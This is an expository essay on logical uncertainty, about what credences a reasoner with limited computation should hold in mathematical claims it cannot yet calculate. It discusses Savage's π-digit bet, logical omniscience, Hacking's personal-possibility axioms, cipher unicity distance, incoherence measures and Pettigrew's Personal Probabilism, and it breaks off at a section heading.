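# Credences under limited computation: what to believe when the answer is settled but cannot be calculated in time

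## Answers that are settled but cannot be calculated in time

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who knows what π is may not know its ten-billionth digit, and someone who knows what a prime number is may be unable to say whether a given 400-digit number is one. Both could find the answer by calculation, without learning anything more about the world, but a reasoner with limited time, memory or computing power (a bounded agent) may be unable to finish the calculation. The standard theory of probability has no obvious way to represent this kind of uncertainty, and philosophers and computer scientists have been looking for one for about sixty years.

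The statistician Leonard J. Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, raised this problem for a theory he had done much to build. In that theory, a probability is one person's degree of belief, and a person's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another. Savage imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if that means spending five hundred dollars on computer time to win a ten-dollar prize. Savage asked whether one could repair the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking," or whether that would "entail paradox."

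The bettor must decide whether to pay for the calculation, which means weighing its cost against the prize. If she sensibly declines, she must still decide what odds to accept. Most people would give any particular digit a one in ten chance, and would think her foolish to stake her house on a 7. Yet on the standard theory one in ten is certainly wrong, because the digit is already settled and each candidate must have a probability of either 0 or 1.

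### Why the axioms leave nothing in between

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. A set of credences is coherent when it agrees with the axioms of probability, which for sentences come to three rules:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. Every logical truth has credence 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

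Since "A or not-A" is a logical truth, the credences in A and in not-A add up to 1, and so no credence can exceed 1. Now let K stand for everything the bettor is certain of, including the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, and let A be the sentence "the digit is 7". Suppose that A does in fact follow from K. Then K and not-A cannot both be true, and the third rule gives

$$cr(K \text{ or not-}A) = cr(K) + cr(\text{not-}A) = 1 + cr(\text{not-}A).$$

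The left side cannot exceed 1, so the credence in not-A is 0 and the credence in A is 1. If the digit is not 7, then not-A follows from K, and the same steps give A a credence of 0. Every sentence provable from what the bettor knows therefore gets a credence of 1, and every refutable one gets 0. The argument holds even if she has not noticed the proof and could not find it in her lifetime.

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. It rules out an intermediate credence (one well away from both 0 and 1) in any claim that a finished calculation would decide.

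Conditionalization, the usual account of learning, does not help here. Under this rule, an agent who learns E replaces its old credence in A with its old credence in A conditional on E, which is cr(A and E) divided by cr(E). If E is a theorem, its credence was already 1, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing. The standard model therefore implies that someone who finishes a long computation has learned nothing from it, which seems wrong.

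A common defence of coherence is the sure-loss argument, also called the Dutch book argument, which says that incoherent credences commit their holder to bets that together lose whatever happens. A bettor who gives 0.1 to "the digit is 7" will pay ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7. If the digit is 3, the ticket is worthless in every logically possible case, so she has bought a certain loss. But to exploit her deliberately, a bookmaker has to know that the digit is not 7, and for that he needs the calculation that she could not finish in time.

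Keeping the theory and making an exception for unfinished calculations leads to a problem, which Bloom and Demski illustrate with a puzzle in *Logical Uncertainty*. The puzzle is whether the googolth digit of π is odd, where a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The natural credence is 0.5. However, one of the two answers contradicts the rules of arithmetic, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including that a bettor will win a billion dollars. If she gives the false answer a credence of 0.5, and gives no claim less credence than she gives to something that implies it, she must give winning the billion a credence of at least 0.5. By this reasoning, she should pay up to 500 million dollars for the bet.

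The same reasoning yields a credence of at least 0.5 that she will not win the billion, and at least 0.5 in every other sentence. If the rule about implication applies without limit, a single intermediate credence in a refutable claim is therefore enough to distort all the others. A bounded agent who wants intermediate credences has to limit deduction itself, so that a sentence does not count as a consequence of the false answer until she has had time to derive it. A large part of the formal accounts concerns how to set that limit while keeping enough logic to give the credences some structure.

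Bloom and Demski also compare the digit with a coin that has already landed heads. The air currents and the movements of the thrower's hand left no chance of tails, yet nobody objects to calling the probability of tails a half. One can describe a world in which the hand moved a little differently and the coin came up tails, and probability theory can spread credence over such worlds. It is much harder to describe a world in which π has another digit in that place, so the usual account of credence, as weight spread over possible ways for things to be, has no possibilities to assign that weight to.

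### Three ways of lacking the answer

The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's challenge in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He held that the problem is entirely general, covering both which sentences are true by logic alone and which sentences follow from others. He distinguished three cases.

In Savage's own case, the bettor knows a method, but it takes too much computation. Schoolbook series for π will produce any digit, given enough time. A present-day computer can find a digit in the millions with very little work. The googolth digit would also take a finite amount of computation, but more than any machine that anyone knows how to build could carry out. The axioms apply to both digits in the same way.

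Hacking next considers a person who knows no method for finding the answer. A mathematician in 1967 would have been in this position if a friend had invited her to bet on Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for all higher powers. She could have searched for a counterexample, but the search would never end if there were none. No one then knew a procedure that was sure to finish, so she could not have paid anyone to tell her what to compute. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The claim had followed from accepted mathematics all along, so a coherent mathematician would have been certain of it in 1967.

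The last case concerns whole classes of questions that no single method can answer. The limit applies only to classes, because any single yes-or-no question is answered correctly either by a program that prints "yes" or by one that prints "no". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure sorts all the sentences of elementary logic into those that are logically true and those that are not. One can search through all possible proofs for a proof of a given sentence. This search eventually finds a proof if one exists but otherwise runs forever, and no general method can tell which will happen while the search is still running.

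No computer, however fast it is or long it runs, can have coherent credences over all of arithmetic if it accepts the axioms. Coherence would require it to give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. Suppose a program did this, printing a credence for any sentence of arithmetic after a finite run. Using a technique that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931, one can construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "this program gives S a credence of at most one half". If the program prints a number above one half for S, a record of the run proves that S is false, so S is refutable and should have received 0. If it prints one half or less, the record proves that S is true, so S should have received 1.

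These cases challenge a theory of credence in different ways. For a remote digit, one could reply that the bettor's credence is only a stopgap, since the bettor could pay to have the digit computed. That reply is weaker for Fermat's theorem in 1967, and it fails for arithmetic as a whole, where no amount of money or patience would make the stopgap unnecessary. Hacking's remedy is to tie a person's credence to what that person has actually worked out.

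### When the evidence is decisive and too costly to read

Ordinary factual questions can raise the same problem as bets on mathematics. Suppose a shopkeeper has ten thousand receipts in a box and wonders whether she took in more money this year than last. The receipts settle the question, but until somebody adds them up, she is in the same position as Savage's bettor. Bloom and Demski give the general reason, which is that a Bayesian reasoner must know what a hypothesis implies before judging how probable some evidence is on that hypothesis.

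Codebreaking provides a sharper example, because the amount of evidence and the amount of work can both be put into figures. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), treated the interception of a secret message as an exercise in Bayesian reasoning. The codebreaker knows the type of cipher and starts with a probability for each key that the sender might have used. Having seen the scrambled text, she can in principle work out a new probability for every key. If all keys were equally likely at the start, the new probability of a key k, given the scrambled text C, is

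$$\Pr(k \mid C) = \frac{\Pr(\text{text that } k \text{ yields from } C)}{\text{sum of the same quantity over all keys}},$$

where the probability of a text is its frequency in ordinary English. A key that turns C into gibberish drops to practically nothing, and a key that turns it into a sensible sentence survives.

How much text does it take before only one key survives? English is redundant: a q is nearly always followed by a u, and most strings of letters are not English at all. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, uses the conventional figures. A letter drawn evenly from an alphabet of 26 carries 4.7 bits of information, a letter of English prose only about 1.5, and the difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy. For a key of 128 bits, which allows 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, the expected number of wrong keys that still produce acceptable English from N letters is close to

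$$2^{\,128 - 3.2N}.$$

With 20 letters, the number of wrong keys that look right is 2<sup>64</sup>, or about eighteen billion billion. With 40 letters it is about one, and each further ten letters divide it by about four billion. Shannon called the length at which the number reaches one the unicity distance. Here it is 128 divided by 3.2, or 40 letters, about the length of a short sentence.

The figure of 40 is an estimate that depends on the assumptions. Shannon put the redundancy of English lower, at about 0.7 decimal digits (2.3 bits) per letter, which puts the crossing at about 55 letters. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, gets about 19 characters for the same key length because he counts text as computers store it, with eight bits per character and much more redundancy in each.

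For the puzzle-page cipher in which each letter stands for another, the formula predicts 28 letters. Shannon reported, by comparison, that 30 letters nearly always had a unique solution, while 20 usually had several. Lin tested the same cipher on passages from six novels and found more than 99% of them uniquely identifiable at 18 letters. Part of the gap arises because Lin's candidate texts all came from those six books, and a shorter list of candidates is easier to narrow down to one. These differences matter little to the philosophical point, because for a message of 100 letters, even on Shannon's cautious figure, the expected number of wrong keys that fit is below one in 10<sup>31</sup>.

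A codebreaker with 100 letters of scrambled English has enough evidence to determine the key. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would put practically all its credence on one key out of 2<sup>128</sup>. But the sum in the formula has 2<sup>128</sup> terms, and a machine that tries a trillion keys a second would need more than five billion billion years to get through half of them. If the codebreaker runs such a machine for a year without finding the key, she will have excluded less than one key in every ten billion billion, and her credence in each of the others will rise by the same negligible fraction. The only credence she can defend that the key's first binary digit is 1 is still one half.

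However, as Shannon pointed out, codebreakers seldom try whole keys one after another. In the puzzle-page cipher, a codebreaker can check a guess about a single letter by itself, for instance against letter frequencies. If each such check halved the remaining keys, 88 checks would replace about 10<sup>26</sup> trials. Whenever a cipher offers a partial check that she could find and carry out, she has reason to favour some keys over others. Designers of modern ciphers try to rule out such checks, and long years of failed attacks are some evidence that they have succeeded, but nobody has proved it for any practical cipher with a short key.

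Cryptography textbooks routinely distinguish whether the evidence determines the key from whether anyone can compute it in time. Stinson's *Cryptography* defines the unicity distance as the average amount of ciphertext an opponent needs to determine the key "given enough computing time". Schneier uses information theory to address whether a cipher can be broken at all, and complexity theory to address whether it can be broken before the heat death of the universe. Shannon's theory gives the probabilities for a codebreaker with unlimited time, but not the quite different probabilities for one with a deadline.

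### Four tests for an account of such credences

An account of what a bounded agent should believe would have to supply them, along with the odds for Savage's bettor. The four tests below are for comparing the candidate accounts. The tests do not come from the works being compared, and some of the writers would reject at least one of them.

1. The agent can compute the credence within its limit.
2. The account gives a number now.
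3. The account gives a reason for that number over its neighbours.
4. The credence reaches 0 or 1 when the calculation is done.

The first test depends on which of two limits is used, but perfect Bayesian reasoning fails it under both. The limit may be a fixed amount of computation for one agent and one question, such as an hour on a laptop. Theorists more often ask for an efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. This requirement is cleaner but looser, because an algorithm can meet it and still miss the deadline.

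The second test is separate because an account may describe only how credences behave in the long run. A guarantee that estimates will eventually converge on the right value is useful, but it may not help the bettor, who has to name her odds tonight.

The third test excludes some rules that pass all the others, such as giving one half to every unfinished yes-or-no question and correcting it when the calculation finishes. This rule takes little computation, always has an answer ready, and ends at 0 or 1. But applied to a digit of π, it gives one half to each of the ten claims "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on. These credences add up to 5, although exactly one of the claims is true. The rule is also badly calibrated. Credences are well calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of claims given 0.8 turn out true. In the digits of π that people have computed, each value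 appears about a tenth of the time, so the claims about digits that this rule gives one half are true about one time in ten.

A scoring rule makes the comparison more precise. It penalises a credence according to its distance from the truth, for example by the square of the difference between the credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Giving 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits brings a penalty of 0.81 for the true digit and 0.01 for each of the nine others, 0.9 in all. Giving 0.5 to each brings a total penalty of 2.5. A bettor who picks one digit at random and is certain of it has a penalty of 0 when she is right and 2 when she is wrong, which averages 1.8. Her credences are all 0 or 1, as the axioms require, but without the calculation she cannot tell which digit should get the 1, and her average penalty is twice that of someone who gives each digit 0.1.

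The fourth test preserves what was right in the standard theory. A finished proof should settle what a bounded agent believes, whatever she believed beforehand, at least if she can trust the proof. Questions with no method of solution may never have a finished calculation, and in that case the test places no constraint on her beliefs.

The third of the four is the hardest to pass. The codebreaker can say why she gives probability one half to each value of the key's first digit, because the sender chose the key at random and nothing she has computed from the message favors either value. A rival with the same message and the same computer may have thought of a better statistic and given one value a probability of 0.9. Both then have a reason for their number, even though they have the same evidence.

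## The view that only 0 or 1 is fully rational

A bettor who gives each possible value of a remote digit of π a credence of 0.1 seems to be doing as well as anyone could. Many philosophers accept this but still hold that she is not fully rational, because a fully rational agent would give the true value a credence of 1 and the others 0. Dogramaci writes in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that this view is very popular among Bayesians, as long as it is about an ideally rational person. Its defenders know that nobody can compute such credences in time, but they think this bears on whether to excuse the bettor and does not change the standard for full rationality.

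### The bets and the penalties

Suppose again that the digit is 3. The bettor has a credence of 0.1 in each value, so $10 is her fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7. If she buys one, she loses $10 in every logically possible case. At the same price, she will also sell a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 3, and she then loses $90 in every logically possible case. If she buys the nine tickets on wrong digits and sells the one on the right digit, she loses $180.

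The same prices would have no flaw in a lottery where someone is about to draw one of ten numbered balls. A ticket on ball 7 gains ninety dollars if that ball is drawn and loses ten otherwise, and no combination of tickets bought and sold at ten dollars each loses money in all ten cases.

The threat of a sure loss seems weak when only someone who knows the digit could carry it out. Hacking also replied that such a bet pays only when somebody finds the answer. Defenders of the sure-loss argument can answer that it never needed an opponent, because the bets reveal a fault in the bettor's valuations. She would pay ten dollars for a ticket that is worth nothing given only what she already accepts about π.

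The accuracy argument, for which Dogramaci cites James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, uses a scoring rule instead of money. Under the squared rule, a credence of 0.1 in "the digit is 7" has a penalty of 0.01, and a credence of 0 has none. The claim is false in every logically possible case, so 0 always does better than 0.1. More generally, for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every logically possible case. For the ten claims about the digit, the coherent set that beats the bettor's assigns 1 to the true claim and 0 to the other nine, which gives a penalty of 0.

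Both arguments depend on what counts as a possible case. For the digit there is only one, so "better in every possible case" means only "better, given that the digit is 3". If all ten values that the bettor cannot rule out counted as cases, her credences would be as safe as they are for the lottery, and no other set of credences would have a lower penalty in all ten. The arguments therefore show what is wrong with 0.1 under a standard that already excludes the nine wrong digits, but they give no reason to apply that standard to someone who cannot exclude them.

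### Why logic might get a stricter standard than fact

Declan Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, tries to explain why rationality should require certainty about every logical truth when nobody thinks it requires knowing all the facts. A juror who reaches the wrong verdict because a witness lied convincingly may have reasoned perfectly. The philosopher Richard Foley had argued that anyone can come nearer to knowing all of logic, but anyone can also come nearer to knowing all the facts, so being able to approach a perfect state does not make that state a requirement of rationality.

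Smithies replies that errors of logic damage reasoning itself, and he borrows an example from David Christensen. Kelly has noticed a grizzly cub close by and knows that being near one is dangerous, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that bear cubs mean danger, but she does not know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, Kelly because she has reasoned badly and Cherry because she lacks a fact. Christensen thinks that removing every mistake like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience, whereas no amount of good reasoning would have told Cherry where Kelly was.

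Smithies also explains where the justification comes from. Experience justifies beliefs about the world but can mislead, whereas logical truths, he holds, justify belief in themselves. On his view, everyone therefore already has conclusive reason to be certain of every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. He defends this view only for logic, but he thinks the same motivations extend to other truths that one can establish without observation. The view would then also cover truths about the digits of π.

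The example of the bear is persuasive because Kelly's missing step is short and she had every reason to take it. Savage's bettor, by contrast, may know that a calculation would settle the digit, know how much work it would take, and correctly decide that the prize does not justify it. Christensen reaches his limit by treating a million omitted steps as a greater degree of the same fault. Someone who thinks that omitting a step is a fault only when the step was worth taking will not accept that limit.

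The philosopher Isaac Levi put the demand in terms of commitment. He held that anyone who accepts the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic is committed to everything that follows from them, even though nobody can work it all out. What a person actually believes is her performance, which he thought she should bring closer to her commitments where she can, through training or tools. The logician Haim Gaifman, whose own theory concerns reasoners with limited resources, criticised Levi's position. One difficulty is that a bettor who is committed to "the digit is 3" but has not worked it out cannot use that commitment to decide whether to pay ten dollars or twenty for a ticket.

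### The lucky guesser

If certainty in every logical truth is the ideal, a person who becomes certain by luck seems to meet it. Elizabeth Jackson (2021), in *Settling the Unsettled*, describes two logic students who consider a tautology that neither recognises as one. The first student gives it a credence of 0.5, and the second simply gives it 1. The second student has the credence that the probability axioms require, but most people would say the first is the rational one.

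Smithies describes a similar pair, Good and Bad. Good proves a theorem and believes it, while Bad believes the same theorem on a blind guess. Smithies distinguishes having a justification for a belief from holding the belief in a justified way. In his view, Good and Bad both have conclusive justification because the theorem is true, but Bad does not hold the belief in a justified way because Bad's method would as easily have led to a falsehood. Good's method is more sensitive to whether a claim is a theorem.

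This solution removes the praise for the guesser, but it has two problems. Jackson discusses a version of the distinction on which 1 is the rational credence to have, but the student at 0.5 is the one who holds a credence rationally. She notes that this conflicts with the usual view that a person can hold an attitude rationally only if it is a rational attitude to have. The solution also requires that everyone's evidence fully supports every tautology, including those the person could not work out even with unlimited time. Jackson doubts that evidence is so independent of the people who have it.

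Smithies avoids the first of these problems by using two standards. Both students fall short of the ideal standard, but the student at 0.5 may be entirely reasonable by the ordinary standard, which allows for human limits. He tests the idea on a list of fifty theorems and fifty negations of theorems, all so complicated that a person sorting them would do no better than chance. The reasonable credence in each is 0.5. If being rational meant having credences near the ideal ones, she would do better by raising her credence in the theorems and lowering it in the negations, but she could do that only by guessing. Smithies concludes that a credence comes closer to the ideal when it is based on better reasoning, whether or not it is nearer to 0 or 1.

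For a bounded agent, the conclusion matters more than his defence of omniscience. The 0.5 in this example comes from how well the person can tell theorems from their negations. For someone with ten candidate digits and no skill at picking among them, the same reasoning gives 0.1. This provides a reason for a number, as the third test requires, but the reason is a limited reasoner's track record, which someone could cite without ever having heard of the ideal.

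### Demanding the impossible

The other familiar objection is that nobody can be obliged to do what nobody can do. There are infinitely many logical truths, some too long for any human to grasp, and no procedure separates all the logical truths from everything else. Smithies accepts these limits but denies that they free anyone from the requirement. Some people with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. They cannot give up the belief, but it is still irrational. He asks why, if a requirement of rationality can bind a person who is unable to meet it, there could not also be one that no human can meet. Christensen similarly says of evaluation that "we need not grade on effort."

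Smithies replies by separating two senses of "ought". In a thin sense, a chef ought to make delicious food even if he has no talent, because that is the standard for chefs. In a thick sense, a person ought to do only what others could fairly blame her for not doing. He holds that we ought to be logically omniscient in the thin sense, and that only the thick sense depends on ability.

Smithies's main illustration, again from Christensen, is a logician who has proved a fairly complex theorem, checked the proof several times, and is offered a bet of her house against a nickel that the theorem is correct. If she is entitled to be certain, she can take the bet without risk. Yet she knows that she makes mistakes, and if she regularly accepted such bets, she would eventually lose her house. Smithies concludes that the ideal standard requires her to take the bet and the ordinary standard requires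 her to refuse it. Under the ordinary standard, she should choose the best option that she can take on the basis of good enough reasoning, and taking this bet would be reckless for anyone who reasons as she does.

Separating the two standards makes omniscience consistent with common sense, since nobody blames the bettor for her credence of 0.1. Smithies says that when the standards conflict, which one we ought to follow depends on whether we are taking human limits into account. A person deciding whether to risk her house has to take them into account, so the ideal standard has little role in her decision.

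Some critics deny that omniscience is even an ideal. In another of Christensen's cases, a logician finishes a proof and then hears from a trusted colleague that someone has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes unnoticed reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it. Smithies thinks that an ideally rational logician would remain certain of the theorem but doubt that sound reasoning had led her to it. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, objects that she would then have to believe that she had reached a certain truth by luck, and that it is irrational to believe this about oneself. He concludes that the requirement to be omniscient can conflict with the requirement to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. If he is right, even a perfect reasoner without limits would sometimes have a credence between 0 and 1 in a theorem.

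### Measuring the shortfall

A softer version of the view keeps the ideal but treats some departures from it as more rational than others. Field (2021) states the worry behind this version by asking whether ideal rationality is worth bothering with if most of us can't reach it. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the book Field is reviewing, answers that getting closer to the ideal is worth something in itself. Staffel argues that coherence is like learning a language, where every improvement brings some of the benefit, rather than like competing for a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing.

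Making the claim precise requires a measure of how incoherent a set of credences is. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, start from the sure-loss argument and ask how fast an opponent can take money from someone who bets at given prices. Because doubling every stake doubles the loss, they divide the sure loss by a measure of the size of the bets. They consider such measures from each party's viewpoint and from a neutral one.

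A bettor who pays $10 for the ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7 loses her $10 when the digit is really 3. The ticket puts $10 of her money and $90 of her opponent's at risk. Dividing her loss by her own $10 gives a rate of 1, but so would any other price above zero, so this measure cannot distinguish a slight error from a large one. Dividing by the opponent's $90 gives about 0.11. Dividing by the full $100 is the neutral choice and gives 0.1. On this neutral measure, the incoherence of a credence in a single claim is the credence itself if the claim is false, and 1 minus the credence if it is true.

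In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane propose such rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They present this as an answer to Savage, whose challenge they take to be how a person can "learn from mere thinking and/or computing". A calculation by random sampling shows what such learning could look like. Suppose a student wants to know what share of a square of side 1 lies under the curve y = 1 − x⁴, with x running from 0 to 1. Calculus gives exactly 0.8. The student knows no calculus, thinks that the share is either 0.75 or 0.8, and gives each a credence of 0.5. On the neutral measure her rate of incoherence is 0.5. She then has a computer pick 100 random points in the square, and 80 of them fall under the curve. By Bayes' rule, this result multiplies the odds on 0.8 by

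$$\left(\frac{0.80}{0.75}\right)^{80}\left(\frac{0.20}{0.25}\right)^{20}\approx 2.0.$$

Her credence in the true value rises to about two thirds, and her rate of incoherence falls to about one third. If 800 of 1,000 points fell under the curve, that rate would be below 0.001. She has learned a mathematical fact gradually, which the standard theory rules out.

But this improvement is not guaranteed. About one in eight sets of 100 points will have 75 or fewer under the curve. With exactly 75, the same rule lowers her credence in the true value to 0.32 and raises her rate of incoherence to 0.68, even though she has followed the evidence correctly. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022), argues more generally that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent less coherent, and that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents are therefore too sensitive to luck. The guesser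 whom Smithies refused to praise would also get an excellent score. The method does not help with a remote digit of π, because nobody knows a feasible random experiment whose results depend noticeably on that digit.

Seidenfeld and colleagues compare their proposal with two older replies to Savage. One weakens the logical structure on which credences are defined. The other uses the statistician I. J. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an imaginary assistant who keeps some information from the statistician. In Savage's bet, the stooge might see the question about π and pass on only that somebody has picked a digit from a long list in which each value appears about equally often. For someone who knows only that, the digit is an ordinary unknown, and a credence of 0.1 is coherent. But the bettor does know that the question is about π, so the device works only if she reasons as though she did not.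 Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore connect it with a failure of the principle of total evidence, which says that people should use everything they know. The resulting credence also depends on what the stooge hides. A stooge who passed on only that some claim of arithmetic is true or false would suggest 0.5.

### Whether closeness to coherence favours 0.1

Staffel argues that credences serve to guide action and to represent the world, and that more coherent credences do both better. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek restates Staffel's result that anyone with incoherent credences has some way of moving towards coherence that is guaranteed both to improve accuracy and to reduce exposure to sure loss.

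The result is most useful when the bettor can see the incoherence herself. Suppose she gives 0.6 to "the digit is odd" and 0.5 to "the digit is even". An opponent who knows nothing about the digit can sell her a $100 ticket on each for $110 in all, and she gets back $100 whichever is true. If she lowers the credences to 0.55 and 0.45, the sure loss disappears. Her squared penalty also falls, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the digit is odd and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it is even. The improvement is small, but she can be sure of it without calculating anything about π. She must still take care which coherent credences she adopts, because 1 and 0 would also be coherent as far as she can tell, but would bring a penalty of 2 if the digit were even.

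This kind of coherence does not require her to give each digit a credence of 0.1. She can see that exactly one of the ten values is right, so her ten credences should add up to 1, which rules out giving one half to each. But 0.91 for the value 4 and 0.01 for each of the others also add up to 1, as do countless other sets of credences, and all of these sets are equally coherent by the relations she has checked.

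Perhaps we could choose among them by their distance from the full ideal, which gives the true digit 1. Jackson lists four distance measures that Staffel discusses. Three of them depend on the gaps between the credences and the ideal ones: the largest gap, the sum of the gaps, and Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. The first two equal what an opponent who knows the digit can win in bets. He wins the largest gap for each dollar of tickets if he trades only the worst-priced one, and the sum of the gaps if he trades one dollar's worth of every ticket.

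| Credences in the ten values | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 for every value | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 for every value | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 for a wrong value, 0 for the rest | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 for the right value, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the bettor must give all ten values the same credence, the largest gap is smallest at one half, the sum of the gaps is smallest at 0, and the sum of the squared gaps is smallest at 0.1. She can see that the first two credences are incoherent, since she knows that exactly one value is right. The squared measure gives the sensible answer because it is smallest when the credence equals the share of claims that are true, which here is one in ten.

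Even then, the result of 0.1 depends mostly on the instruction to treat the values alike. Without it, every measure in the table ranks a credence of 1 in the right digit highest, and ranks even 0.91 in the right digit above an even spread. The ideal gives no reason to treat the ten values alike, because an agent who knows every consequence of the definition of π knows which one is correct. Staffel allows for norms besides coherence, including principles that tell people to divide their credence equally among symmetrical options. Such a principle would give 0.1 if the values were symmetrical relative to what the bettor has worked out, but that symmetry depends on her own position, which distance from the ideal does not measure.

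Staffel intends her theory for evaluating thinkers from outside, and she thinks a particular thinker cannot use it to work out how to change their credences. Jackson found this restriction slightly disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. It seems right for the digit, because only someone who has already calculated it can say how far the bettor's credences are from the ideal.

In *When Epistemic Models Misfire*, Scott Sturgeon (2023) questions whether an account of everyday rationality has to start from the ideal. He compares this with politics, where some theorists judge a reform by how close it brings a society to perfect justice, and others ask only which available reforms would be an improvement. Everyday rationality could work in the second way. A credence would then be rational because of the inference, attention and double-checking that went into it, which we could recognise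 without knowing what a perfect reasoner believes.

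## The view that credence should fit what the agent has worked out

In Hacking's theory, a bettor's credences have to fit only what she has worked out so far. He supported this by pointing out that a real bet pays only when somebody finds out the answer. If two friends bet on the googolth digit of π, neither will ever collect. If they bet on the millionth digit and one of them has already looked it up, he can win whatever the other is willing to stake, but her losses show only that he knew more than she did. Anyone who takes bets on a race after watching the finish has the same advantage.

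Some prices guarantee a bettor a loss even against an opponent who knows no more than she does. If she pays $50 for each of ten $100 tickets, one on each possible digit, she spends $500 and gets back $100. The sure-loss argument therefore supports coherence, but only over the cases that are possible as far as the bettor can tell.

### Rules for what a person has not ruled out

Hacking called a claim personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. His axioms have the same form as the standard ones, with personal possibility in place of logical possibility. In substance they come to this:

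1. No credence is below 0.
2. If it is not personally possible for the agent that A is false, her credence in A is 1.
3. If it is not personally possible for her that A and B are both true, and she knows that C is the sentence "A or B", her credence in C is her credence in A plus her credence in B.

Under Hacking's axioms, a wrong digit's contradiction with the definition of π doesn't affect the bettor's credence until she discovers it. Until then, she may give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. When she finishes the calculation, she rules out nine of them and her credence in the tenth has to be 1, so she has learned something from her work.

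Hacking compared someone betting on products of binary numbers with someone betting on stops on the London Underground. In a simple version, Ann knows how to multiply in binary and has ten seconds to name her odds that 1011 times 1101 contains exactly five ones. Ben has ten seconds to name his odds that two stations are eight stops apart, and he has a map folded in his pocket. Each could find the answer in about a minute. The product is 10001111, so on the standard theory Ann is incoherent unless her credence is 1, while Ben may have an intermediate credence. On Hacking's theory, Ann and Ben are in the same position, because neither has had time to exclude the other answers.

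### Accuracy from the agent's own position

The accuracy argument depends on the same choice of cases. Hacking had discussed only bets, and Richard Pettigrew later extended his point to accuracy.

We may call a choice irrational because some alternative does better in every case, and Pettigrew asks which cases should count. If only the actual case counted, every losing bet would be irrational. Counting only the cases that are really possible is still too strict. Someone may not know that the activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Carmichael and Ture are not two people in any possible case, but she is not irrational if she bets as though they might be, since nothing she has learned excludes it. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat logic differently. Roughly, he thinks being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective.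 The cases that count are therefore those the person has not ruled out by observation, testimony, proof or any other kind of thinking.

A defender of omniscience such as Smithies could accept this as an account of ordinary rationality, and Pettigrew accepts omniscience as a requirement on agents with unlimited computation and memory. They disagree about whether the bettor who gives each digit a credence of 0.1 falls short of a standard that applies to her.

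Pettigrew calls his norm Personal Probabilism. Let w₁ to wₙ be the cases that a person has not ruled out, and let vᵢ(X) be 1 if X is true in case wᵢ and 0 if it is false. Her credences satisfy the norm if there are weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that for every claim X

$$cr(X) = \lambda_1 v_1(X) + \lambda_2 v_2(X) + \dots + \lambda_n v_n(X).$$

Bruno de Finetti proved that credences of this form, and no others, are safe from combinations of bets that lose in all n cases. Joel Predd and colleagues later proved the matching result for penalties. Under the squared rule and many other scoring rules, credences have an alternative with a lower penalty in all n cases if and only if they do not have this form.

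Pettigrew illustrates the norm with someone who has credences in just three sentences, A, B and C. C is in fact the sentence "A or B", but she has not noticed. For her there are eight cases, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and the norm permits any credences, even a lower credence in C than in A. When she notices what C is, she can rule out four of the eight cases. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of those two credences. If she later finds that A and B cannot both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum.

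For the bettor on π there are ten cases, one for each digit. The norm permits any ten non-negative credences that add up to 1, so it does not require a credence of 0.1 in each.

One reason to prefer 0.1 comes from looking at many digits together. Suppose the bettor has to use the same credence c in "this digit is 7" for a long stretch of digits, of which a tenth are sevens. Under the squared rule, her average penalty is

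$$0.1(1-c)^2 + 0.9c^2 = 0.09 + (c-0.1)^2.$$

A credence of 0.1 that a digit of π is 7 gives an average squared error of 0.09, a credence of 0 gives 0.10, and a credence of 1 gives 0.90. Compared with 0.1, a credence of 0 does better by 0.01 on the nine digits in ten that aren't sevens, but worse by 0.19 on each seven. The first million decimal places of π contain 99,800 sevens, so the three averages are correct to three decimal places for those digits.

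This reasoning depends on how often sevens occur, and neither Hacking's axioms nor Pettigrew's norm requires her to use that fact. Nobody has proved that sevens will continue to make up a tenth of the digits.

### Sentences about what implies what

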